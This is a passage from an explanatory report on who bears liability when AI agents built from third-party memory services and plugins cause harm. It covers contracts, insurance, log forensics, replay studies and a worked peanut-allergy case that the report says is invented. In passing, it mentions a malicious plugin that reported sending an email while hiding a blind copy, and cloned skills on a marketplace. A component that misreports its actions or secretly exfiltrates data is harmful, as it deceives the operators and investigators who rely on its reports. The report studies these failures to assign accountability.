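It is uncertain whether such terms are enforceable against consumers. US federal rules limit what a consumer loses to unauthorised electronic transfers, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. But the protection generally doesn't cover transfers made by someone the consumer gave access to, until the consumer tells the bank to stop allowing them. Regulators wrote that exception for people, and courts have yet to settle how it applies to software that doesn't follow its instructions. California is examining whether the banks are shifting losses unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms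 That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

The bank's terms may not protect agent developers. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, by Melcher, Culp and Harned, describes the division of liability among developers, platforms and users as unresolved. It advises developers to log the terms their agents accept and to document their design choices, since the outcome of a dispute may depend on those records.

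### Outsiders and open-source code

A contract binds only the companies and people who agreed to it. If the burst pipes cost a homeowner €90,000 and the developer is liable under product liability law, the developer has to pay the homeowner in full, even if its contract with the memory provider caps the provider's liability at €2,400. The cap may then limit what the developer recovers from the provider. A contract can also remove the developer's EU right of recourse against a small software supplier.

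An indemnity works the same way. The homeowner still claims from the developer, which then asks the provider to reimburse it. If the provider is bankrupt, the indemnity is worth little.

Developers who use free open-source software usually have nobody to recover losses from. They have paid nothing and have no contract with the author beyond the licence. Common licences, including the Apache licence that covers Mem0's open-source package, provide the code "as is", without warranties, and exclude liability as far as the law allows. Early terms for MemGPT, an open-source memory project, capped liability at $4.20 and required users to cover claims against the project's contributors. The practical remedy is to pay a company to support the code and accept liability for it, which the Apache licence expressly permits.

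### How insurers treat agent losses

Insurance could cover the losses that contracts leave with the shop and the developer, but insurers have been narrowing ordinary policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk that excludes injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. Not every policy contains such an exclusion, so a developer has to check its own policy. If a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer and the customer may disagree about whether it covers an agent's mistake.

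| Loss | Policy that might respond | Why it might not pay |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's agent refunds a stranger after a false email | The shop's crime policy | It may require that someone deceived an employee or broke into a system |
| The shop sues the developer over the refunds | The developer's professional liability policy | An AI exclusion, or a contract in which the developer promised more than the law requires |
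| The homeowner's pipes burst | The developer's general or product liability policy | An exclusion for generative AI |
| A memory provider leaks records | The developer's cyber policy | A lower limit for failures at outside suppliers |

Specialist policies fill some of these gaps. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. To claim for a memory service that has deteriorated, a developer would need evidence of how it performed before, such as saved results from nightly tests.

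The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance to certification under AIUC-1, its own standard for agents, which includes independent testing. The certificate is a kind of attestation. Insurers have given little public sign that they also require a bill of materials. They would have good reason to, because a fault in one popular memory service could lead to claims involving hundreds of insured agents at once, and an insurer can't estimate that exposure without knowing which agents use the service.

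### What to negotiate, and in what order

A developer should start with the terms it would need to prove a claim, which also tend to cost the provider least:

1. **Evidence.** Prompt notice of incidents, the history of disputed records, and search logs kept for an agreed period.
2. **Notice of change.** Warning of new extraction models, ranking methods and sub-suppliers, whether or not the provider considers them material.
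3. **The cap.** A fixed sum for the worst failures, such as mixing up customers' records, because a sum based on fees will be tiny for a cheap service.
4. **Indemnity.** Cover for outsiders' claims, under the higher cap or outside it. Negotiating this before the cap could produce an indemnity worth €2,400.
5. **Warranties.** Specific promises that a court can test, such as keeping each record's source label.
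6. **Sub-suppliers and audits.** The same duties for the companies behind the service, and a right to inspect after an incident if the annual audit report doesn't explain it.

The developer should also ask the provider for proof of insurance that covers AI and the liability the provider is accepting. A start-up may accept liability of up to €1 million without having the money to pay it.

Small buyers usually have to accept a supplier's published terms, but they can choose between plans. Zep makes its security promises only to customers on paid plans, and Mem0 makes its own only to customers with an order form. Buyers can also propose a neutral standard contract. Zep has accepted such terms before, since its *Terms of Service* (2024) used a form published by Common Paper. Buyers should save a dated copy of the terms they accept and avoid promising their own customers more than their suppliers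 promise them.

Limiting what the agent can do often protects a small buyer more than any contract clause the buyer could negotiate. The €500 daily cap on the payment account would have kept the loss over the holiday weekend below the €2,400 that the developer can recover under the memory provider's contract.

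## Deciding who should answer after a failure

A spending cap can limit a financial loss, but it can't undo an injury. Suppose a home-care company gives its customers an assistant that plans and orders their meals. The agent developer built it with a small start-up's hosted memory service and a meal-ordering plugin from a marketplace. The memory service keeps a short profile of each customer and rewrites it after every conversation. The case and its figures are invented.

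- **12 October:** A customer tells the assistant that she has a severe peanut allergy, and the service adds this to her profile.
- **3 November:** The memory provider switches to a new extraction model that writes shorter profiles. It tells nobody.
- **6 November:** The customer asks for spicier food. The service rewrites her profile and drops the allergy.
- **9 November:** The assistant orders chicken satay, which comes with peanut sauce. It leaves the order form's optional allergy field empty. The customer eats the meal and suffers a lasting injury.

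Her medical care and lost income come to €300,000. At this point, the care company knows only that its assistant ordered the wrong meal.

### How to investigate

1. **Stop the agent and preserve its memory.** The care company switches off meal orders and asks all its customers about allergies. The developer blocks new writes to memory, because another conversation could change the profile again. The developer and the provider copy the records, their earlier versions, the search index and the settings, and give a hash of the copy to someone outside both companies. Nobody corrects the profile before the copy is complete.
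2. **Collect logs from every party.** The care company asks for them on the first day, since suppliers routinely delete old logs.
3. **Build one timeline.** Where two companies recorded the same event, the investigator compares their entries and corrects for differences between their clocks.
4. **Replay the task** with and without the suspect record or plugin, using a test account that can't place real orders.
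5. **Work out each party's contribution:** what it did, what it could have known, and what it could have stopped.
6. **Assign explanation, repair and payment separately.**

| Party | What to ask for | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Care company | Settings, staff notes, the customer's complaints | What the company knew about her allergy |
| Agent developer | Full prompts, memory searches, plugin calls, approvals | Whether the model read about the allergy |
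| Memory provider | Every version of the profile, and the extraction model behind each | When the allergy disappeared, and why |
| Plugin author | The order as it arrived, and the plugin's version | Whether the plugin changed the order |
| Marketplace | The version it reviewed | Whether the reviewed plugin was the one running |

In this case, the profile's history shows the allergy on 5 November but not on 6 November. The developer's log shows that the model read the shortened profile three days later.

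If the logs are less clear, the investigator can narrow down the fault by replacing one stage at a time. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a test that first gives the agent a perfect search of its existing records, then gives it the correct facts directly. Here, a perfect search would not have found the allergy, because the record no longer contained it. Supplying the fact directly would have prevented the order, so the fault lies in how the service wrote the profile. According to the paper, such a test identifies a candidate stage, not an exact cause.

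### Replaying the order

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so one rerun proves little. Suppose the investigator runs the assistant 20 times under each of four conditions:

| Condition | Result in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Profile as it was on 9 November | 14 orders containing peanuts |
| Same profile with the allergy restored | None |
| Same profile with a harmless line of equal length added | 13 orders containing peanuts |
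| Original profile, with a plugin that rejects an empty allergy field | The assistant asks the customer 6 times and enters "none" 14 times |

The runs with the harmless line show that not just any change to the profile would have prevented the order. The last row suggests that a stricter plugin would have helped only sometimes. Zero orders in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so a court may want more runs.

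The investigator should also ask the provider to replay the conversation of 6 November with both extraction models. If the old model keeps the allergy in all 20 runs and the new one drops it in 11 of 20, the provider's change very probably caused the loss. Only the provider can run this test, and only if it kept the old model.

The restored line has to appear in the same place and with the same source label as the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment in which models flagged identical false claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than from the model's own reasoning.

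Even a perfect copy of the stored state may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored identical copies of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. In all 24 situations they tried, five copies agreed with one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 situations at a 5% tool failure rate, and in 20 at a 20% rate. The saved state left out the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

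That experiment shows that investigators shouldn't trust a replay merely because its repetitions agree. It used no language model, so it doesn't show how often the problem would change an agent's decisions. Investigators should first compare an unaltered replay with the original log. An exact match may be impossible with a hosted model, in which case they will have to compare how often each outcome occurs.

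### What hand-off logs must hold

The care assistant is a single agent. If it had asked another company's nutrition agent to choose the meal, the investigator would also need a record of the messages between the two agents. Srinivasan would require a log at every hand-off showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. A verifiable identity standard would link each agent to its developer, since a detailed log is of little use if nobody can tell whose agent it describes.

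*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample log entry with the time, both agents' identities, the skill used, the permissions, the outcome, and identifiers that link the task to the one that caused it. It has no field for the text of the instructions or for either agent's version. An investigator could see that the assistant had asked for a meal plan, but not whether it had mentioned the allergy.

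A log should also show under whose authority an agent acted. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that ordinary logs can't always show this. Suppose a daughter asks the assistant to stock her mother's kitchen while a nurse asks it to plan the week's dinners. The assistant does both jobs at once, using the same plugin. The log lists every order correctly, but its entries fit several ways of dividing the orders between the two requests. The remedy is to attach an identifier for the request to each action as it happens, and to link that identifier to any further request one agent makes of another.

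#### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for AI give log fields common names, so an investigator can combine records from different companies. According to AAIF, a run appears as a tree, with the agent at the top and its model and tool calls below.

| What the investigator needs | What the conventions offer |
|---|---|
| The agent and its version | Both, if available |
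| The conversation | An identifier, if available |
| The text the model read | Only if the operator switches it on |
| The memory record | Identifiers for the store and the record in a 2026 proposal; the text is optional |
| The request that authorised the action | A custom field can carry it, but the standard doesn't define it |
| The company that built the agent | No dedicated field; the "provider" field names the model's supplier |

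The first three rows and the last follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The memory fields come from *feat* (nagkumar91, 2026), a draft addition that would record Mem0's operations. Reviewers postponed three proposed fields that an investigator would want: a memory's expiry date, the agent it belongs to, and the conversation it belongs to.

With message text logging switched off, the care assistant's log would show that it searched memory and then ordered a meal, but not that the profile lacked the allergy. Developers have a good reason to leave it off, because the text contains health data. A sensible compromise is to keep the full text only for actions that could cause serious harm, under restricted access and for a fixed period.

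*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions were still in development in August 2026 and had no official release. They now cover memory operations, but an agent's software has to produce the records before anyone can read them. Wang works for a company that sells such software, though the point applies to any supplier.

#### Whether the other side will accept the log

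A company can use its own log to help stop the harm, but that log may not settle a dispute. If the provider's log shows that it sent a warning about the new extraction model and the developer's log shows no warning, neither company has to accept the other's record. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) makes this point about conflicting records.

Signed receipts would settle that dispute. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) proposes storing each message with evidence of who wrote it, whether the recipient acknowledged it and whether anyone altered the log afterwards. An outsider could check this evidence even after the original systems had shut down. A receipt would prove that the developer got the warning, but not that it was accurate.

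*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) grades logs by how hard they are to alter. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the next, the system lets companies add entries but not change or delete them. Above that, each entry contains a hash that links it to the previous entry, so a later change breaks the chain. At the highest level, a digital signature lets outsiders check the log without trusting the company that kept it. In the paper's tests, checking each action in advance and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a weak reason for keeping logs that are easier to alter.

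Nian and colleagues also prove that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, no matter how many events the log contains. If the developer's rule is "never order food without checking allergies" and the log doesn't record allergy checks, an investigator can't tell whether the assistant broke the rule.

Even a complete, signed log may contain a false report. *ExecWeave* (2026) points out that application logs can record what a tool reported instead of what it did. The postmark-mcp plugin, for example, correctly reported that it had sent an email but left out the hidden copy. Investigators therefore need records from a system that the suspect component doesn't control, such as the mail server.

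### How accurately people and models find the faulty part

Investigators will increasingly use AI models to read these logs. Research since 2025 suggests that the models can provide useful leads but are wrong too often for a court to rely on their conclusions alone.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the first benchmark for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure. The best method named the right agent in just over half of cases. Finding the exact step was much harder, with accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% on the benchmark's two parts. The models tested are now old, and the logs recorded what the agents produced but not what they read.

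Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much the missing information matters. They collected 220 failures with complete logs and asked models to find the component and the step at fault:

| Evidence | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete logs | 66% | 30% |
| Complete logs and the ability to rerun the agent | 67% | 33% |

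Complete logs helped far more than reruns did, so a company that withholds the prompts its agent read withholds some of the most useful evidence. Newer models would probably do better, but they can't recover inputs that nobody recorded.

Memory failures are harder to trace because the error may come from a much earlier conversation. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied 160 such failures in four memory systems. GPT-5.4 found the faulty operation in 19% of cases when it read the log as one long text, and in 46% when it had a tool for searching the individual operations. On Mem0, the best method was to follow the links from each message to the records it produced, which found the faulty operation in 59% of cases. An investigator needs the same links to trace a record to its source.

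Deng and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each question, which an investigator won't always have. Their analysis of Mem0 also found that extraction tended to keep general information about users and drop details, as happened with the allergy in the invented case.

#### Why a high score can mislead

A method for identifying which step caused an agent's failure can score well without reading the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always blaming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on the benchmarks they examined, because of how people had labelled the failures. They could confirm a decisive step by replay in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). In most of the others, the agent had given up while it could still have completed the task.

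Some researchers avoid disputed labels by planting the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) collects 12,326 failures, each made by adding one error to a run that had succeeded. *MemDoctor* (2026) plants errors in memory and compares the results with matched runs. This makes the cause certain, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scored models on whether their diagnosis could repair the failure. Each model read a failed run from a simulated online shop and replaced one action, and the original agent continued from there. The score subtracts the success rate of a rerun with the original action, because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. Reruns from a random step succeeded 28% of the time without any correction.

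Of 13 recent models, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51 percentage points, though its lead over the others was not statistically significant. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time. A judge who receives one AI-written diagnosis should therefore ask for several independent ones and a replay that tests them.

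A successful repair doesn't prove who was at fault. The customer would have been safe if the provider had kept the allergy record, if the developer had checked the order, or if the plugin had required an answer. Replay can show that each of these changes would have helped, but not which company had a duty to make it.

Hindsight also makes mistakes look easier to catch. GPT-6.1 Sol improved success by 45 points when it was told that a run had failed, but by only 31 when it had to intervene during the run, before the outcome was known. Investigators should judge the developer by what it could have noticed before the injury.

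### Assigning the explanation and the repair

The memory provider has to explain why the profile changed, because only it has the old and new extraction models. The developer has to explain the order and give the customer a single account of what happened, so that she doesn't have to piece one together from five companies.

Repair takes more than restoring one profile. The provider should search all its customers' stores for every fact the new model dropped and tell the affected developers. The developer should move allergies to an ordinary database field that no model can rewrite. The care company should keep meal ordering turned off until both have finished.

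These duties don't depend on who eventually pays. If the provider waits for a court to assign blame before it looks for other missing allergies, somebody else may get hurt.

### Who could have prevented the injury most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and accident prevention. One way is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent the next one.

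A judge can test this with an estimate of the risk before the injury. If the care company's customers had a 2% chance per year of one such injury, the expected loss was 2% of €300,000, or €6,000 a year.

| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost | Risk removed | Expected loss left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | €0 | 0% | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| Agent developer | Keep allergies in a fixed field and check every order | €1,200 | 90% | €600 | €1,800 |
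| Memory provider | Test each new extraction model on safety facts | €800 | 60% | €2,400 | €3,200 |
| Plugin author | Reject orders with an empty allergy field | €500 | 30% | €4,200 | €4,700 |
| Marketplace | Test meal plugins before listing them | €2,000 | 5% | €5,700 | €7,700 |
| Care company | Confirm every customer's allergies each month | €9,000 | 80% | €1,200 | €10,200 |

The agent developer is the cheapest cost avoider, at a total cost of €1,800. The plugin author's precaution costs less but would have left most of the risk in place. The developer's check would have worked whatever the memory service did, so the developer didn't need to know about the new extraction model.

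The result depends on the estimates. The provider would become the cheapest cost avoider if the developer's check cost more than €2,600 or removed less than two-thirds of the risk. Each company has a reason to exaggerate its own costs, so a judge should ask what similar companies spend on the same precaution. The judge should also ask for risk estimates made before the accident, because a reasonable estimate of 2% seems far too low after someone has been hospitalised.

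Under Calabresi's test, it can seem that only one party needs to act when precautions by both may be worthwhile. The economists William Landes and Richard Posner distinguished these situations in a 1980 article on accidents with several wrongdoers. In the table, the provider's test costs €8,000 a year, or €800 for each of ten similar agents. Once the developer has added its check, the provider's test isn't worthwhile because it would prevent only a further €360 of expected loss per agent. If the provider serves 100 similar agents, the cost per agent falls to €80 and both companies should act. This assumes that the provider's test catches the same share of the errors the developer's check misses as it does of errors in general.

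A memory service with many customers can justify far more testing than any one of them could. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and Kolhe, 2026) provides separate tests of how a service summarises, stores and retrieves information, and a provider could run tests like these before each change.

### Who pays the €300,000

Suppose a court finds three companies liable. It assigns 50% of the responsibility to the developer for leaving the record of a life-threatening allergy in a profile that a model could rewrite, and 40% to the memory provider for dropping that record without notice. The care company gets 10% for letting the assistant order food without asking how it handled allergies. The plugin and the marketplace worked as promised, so their operators owe nothing.

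| Rule and circumstances | Customer bears | Developer pays | Memory provider pays | Care company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability, all can pay | €0 | €150,000 | €120,000 | €30,000 |
| Proportional shares, all can pay | €0 | €150,000 | €120,000 | €30,000 |
| Joint liability, provider insolvent | €0 | €250,000 | €0 | €50,000 |
| Proportional shares, provider insolvent | €120,000 | €150,000 | €0 | €30,000 |
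| Joint liability, developer paid first and had waived recourse against the provider | €0 | €270,000 | €0 | €30,000 |

If every company can pay, the two rules lead to the same final shares. But under proportional shares, the customer has to prove each company's part in the failure and collect three payments.

The choice between joint liability and proportional shares matters most when the provider is insolvent. Under joint liability, the other companies cover its €120,000. In the table, they split that sum five to one, the ratio of their own shares, as they normally would under German law. Under proportional shares, the customer loses the €120,000, although she did nothing wrong and never chose the provider. Joint liability allocates the risk of insolvency better, because the developer chose the provider and could have asked for proof of insurance.

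The investigation may fail to show which part caused the harm. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission proposed a rule for companies that jointly supply parts of one technological unit. If the injured person can prove that at least one part caused the harm, but not which one, all the companies that may be responsible would be jointly liable. Each company would then have a strong reason to keep logs, because it could use them to reduce its own share of the liability.

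### Who should answer first

#### The deployer

In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance. The best argument for making the deployer answer first is that it decides to use the agent, profits from it and is the company the injured person knows. It can also limit what the agent may do.

The argument is weaker for the care company, which couldn't see the profile change and whose only available precaution was expensive. It is stronger when a deployer switches off a safeguard or gives an agent permissions that the developer advised against. But a deployer can reasonably be the customer's first contact even if it passes most of the cost on to its suppliers.

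#### The agent developer

The case for holding the developer responsible has a long history in product law. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court wrote that the maker of a finished car can't escape liability by tracing a defect to another company's part. Unlike the buyer, a carmaker can choose its suppliers and inspect their parts.

An agent developer likewise chooses the memory service, sees what reaches the model and can require a check before each action. The main objection is that the developer can't inspect a hosted service the way a carmaker can inspect a brake. This hardly matters in the care case, because the developer could have checked the order without inspecting the service.

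#### The memory provider, for defects only it can see

In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed asking which party was best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. For a hidden change to extraction, that party is often the provider, because customers cannot test a new model before its release and one test by the provider can protect all of them.

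Similarly, the 2019 expert group distinguished two kinds of operator, the company that uses a technology and the one that provides continuing support behind it, and proposed strict liability for whichever had more control over the risk. The proposal covered only technology that is used outside private settings and can cause serious harm, so it would not have covered the care assistant.

A memory provider may not know whether its customers store lunch preferences or allergies, so it should be only partly responsible for losing a detail that the developer knew was critical but never marked as critical. It should be fully responsible for returning the wrong customer's record, because that is a defect in any use.

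#### The marketplace

Reinier Kraakman, a law professor, argued in 1986 that the law can sometimes prevent wrongdoing by making "gatekeepers" responsible, meaning outsiders who can stop a wrongdoer by refusing to cooperate. The strategy makes most sense when the wrongdoer is hard to find or punish, as anonymous plugin publishers often are.

This reasoning applies to Vercel, which displayed the cloned Paperclip skills on its trending list. But a marketplace could have done little for the care company's customer, because the meal plugin did what its author promised. Gatekeeper liability therefore suits impersonation and known malware much better than harmful combinations of components that each work properly. If marketplaces were liable for more than impersonation and known malware, they might reject unknown authors to protect themselves.

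#### The developer of the coordinating agent

Srinivasan suggests that lawmakers could presume that the developer of a coordinating agent bears primary responsibility when that agent hands work to other agents that no person chose. The developer could rebut this presumption with evidence. Srinivasan's other two options for lawmakers are joint liability and proportional fault.

Its main strength is that it requires records from the party best able to see the hand-offs. If the care assistant had delegated the meal to another company's nutrition agent, the assistant's developer would have to show that the assistant passed on the allergy and that the other agent ignored it, and would remain responsible if it had kept no log.

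The presumption could be unfair if the coordinating developer is a small firm and the agent it called belongs to a large one that refuses to share its logs. Lawmakers could shift the presumption to any company that withholds relevant records. They would also have to define "coordinating", since agents can delegate to each other.

The best approach in the care case is to let the customer claim from the developer under joint liability and let the developer recover the provider's share. If logs were missing, a presumption against the developer would help the customer. These rules don't require a new duty for the plugin author or the marketplace.

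### Objections to these rules

#### The burden on small and unpaid maintainers

A volunteer who earns nothing from a meal plugin can't insure against a €300,000 claim. Making the plugin author liable would also do little for safety in the care case, because the author's precaution removes only 30% of the risk. EU product law already takes the better approach of holding liable the developer that builds the free code into a paid product.

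Volunteers can still help explain and repair failures by keeping old versions available, describing what each release changes and reporting compromised accounts. Companies that depend on their work should pay for anything more demanding.

A small company that sells a memory service is in a different position, because it can include the cost of insurance in its price. If it is exempt from paying for failures, competitors that test their models properly will look expensive by comparison.

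#### Weaker care by those who can pass on losses

Joint liability might make a company careless if it expects somebody else to pay. In the care case, a developer with a 50% share would save roughly €2,700 a year in expected payments by adding its €1,200 check, so it would still have a reason to add it. If a contract let the developer recover the whole loss from the provider, the check would save it nothing.

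The provider's incentive to test can disappear in the same way. If it had to pay its full 40% share, its €800 test would save it €1,440 a year in expected payments. If its contract capped that share at €2,400, the test would save it about €29 a year. A company that can't afford to pay for the harm it causes also has too little reason to prevent it, a problem the economist Steven Shavell described in 1986. If the provider had only €20,000, the test would save it at most €240 a year.

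Each company that could have prevented the harm should bear part of the loss, so that it has a reason to be careful. An agent developer can insist on this when it negotiates the cap on the provider's liability. Insurance can make a provider less careful, but an insurer can charge more to a provider that skips its tests.

#### Safe harbours earned by paperwork

Companies sometimes ask for protection from lawsuits if they follow a recognised standard. Since 2018, Ohio law has given companies with a qualifying cybersecurity programme a defence to certain claims after a data breach. Supporters argue that clear rules encourage companies to invest in security and spare careful ones from expensive lawsuits.

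Companies might buy a certificate and neglect the work it is supposed to certify. In the care case, the memory provider might hold a clean audit report even though nobody had tested the new extraction model on allergies.

Protection should therefore depend on evidence about the version and the failure in question. A provider could earn a presumption of reasonable care by producing dated test results for the extraction model that wrote the 6 November profile, including tests of safety facts. The customer could still try to prove the tests were inadequate. The presumption should apply only to claims that require proof of fault.
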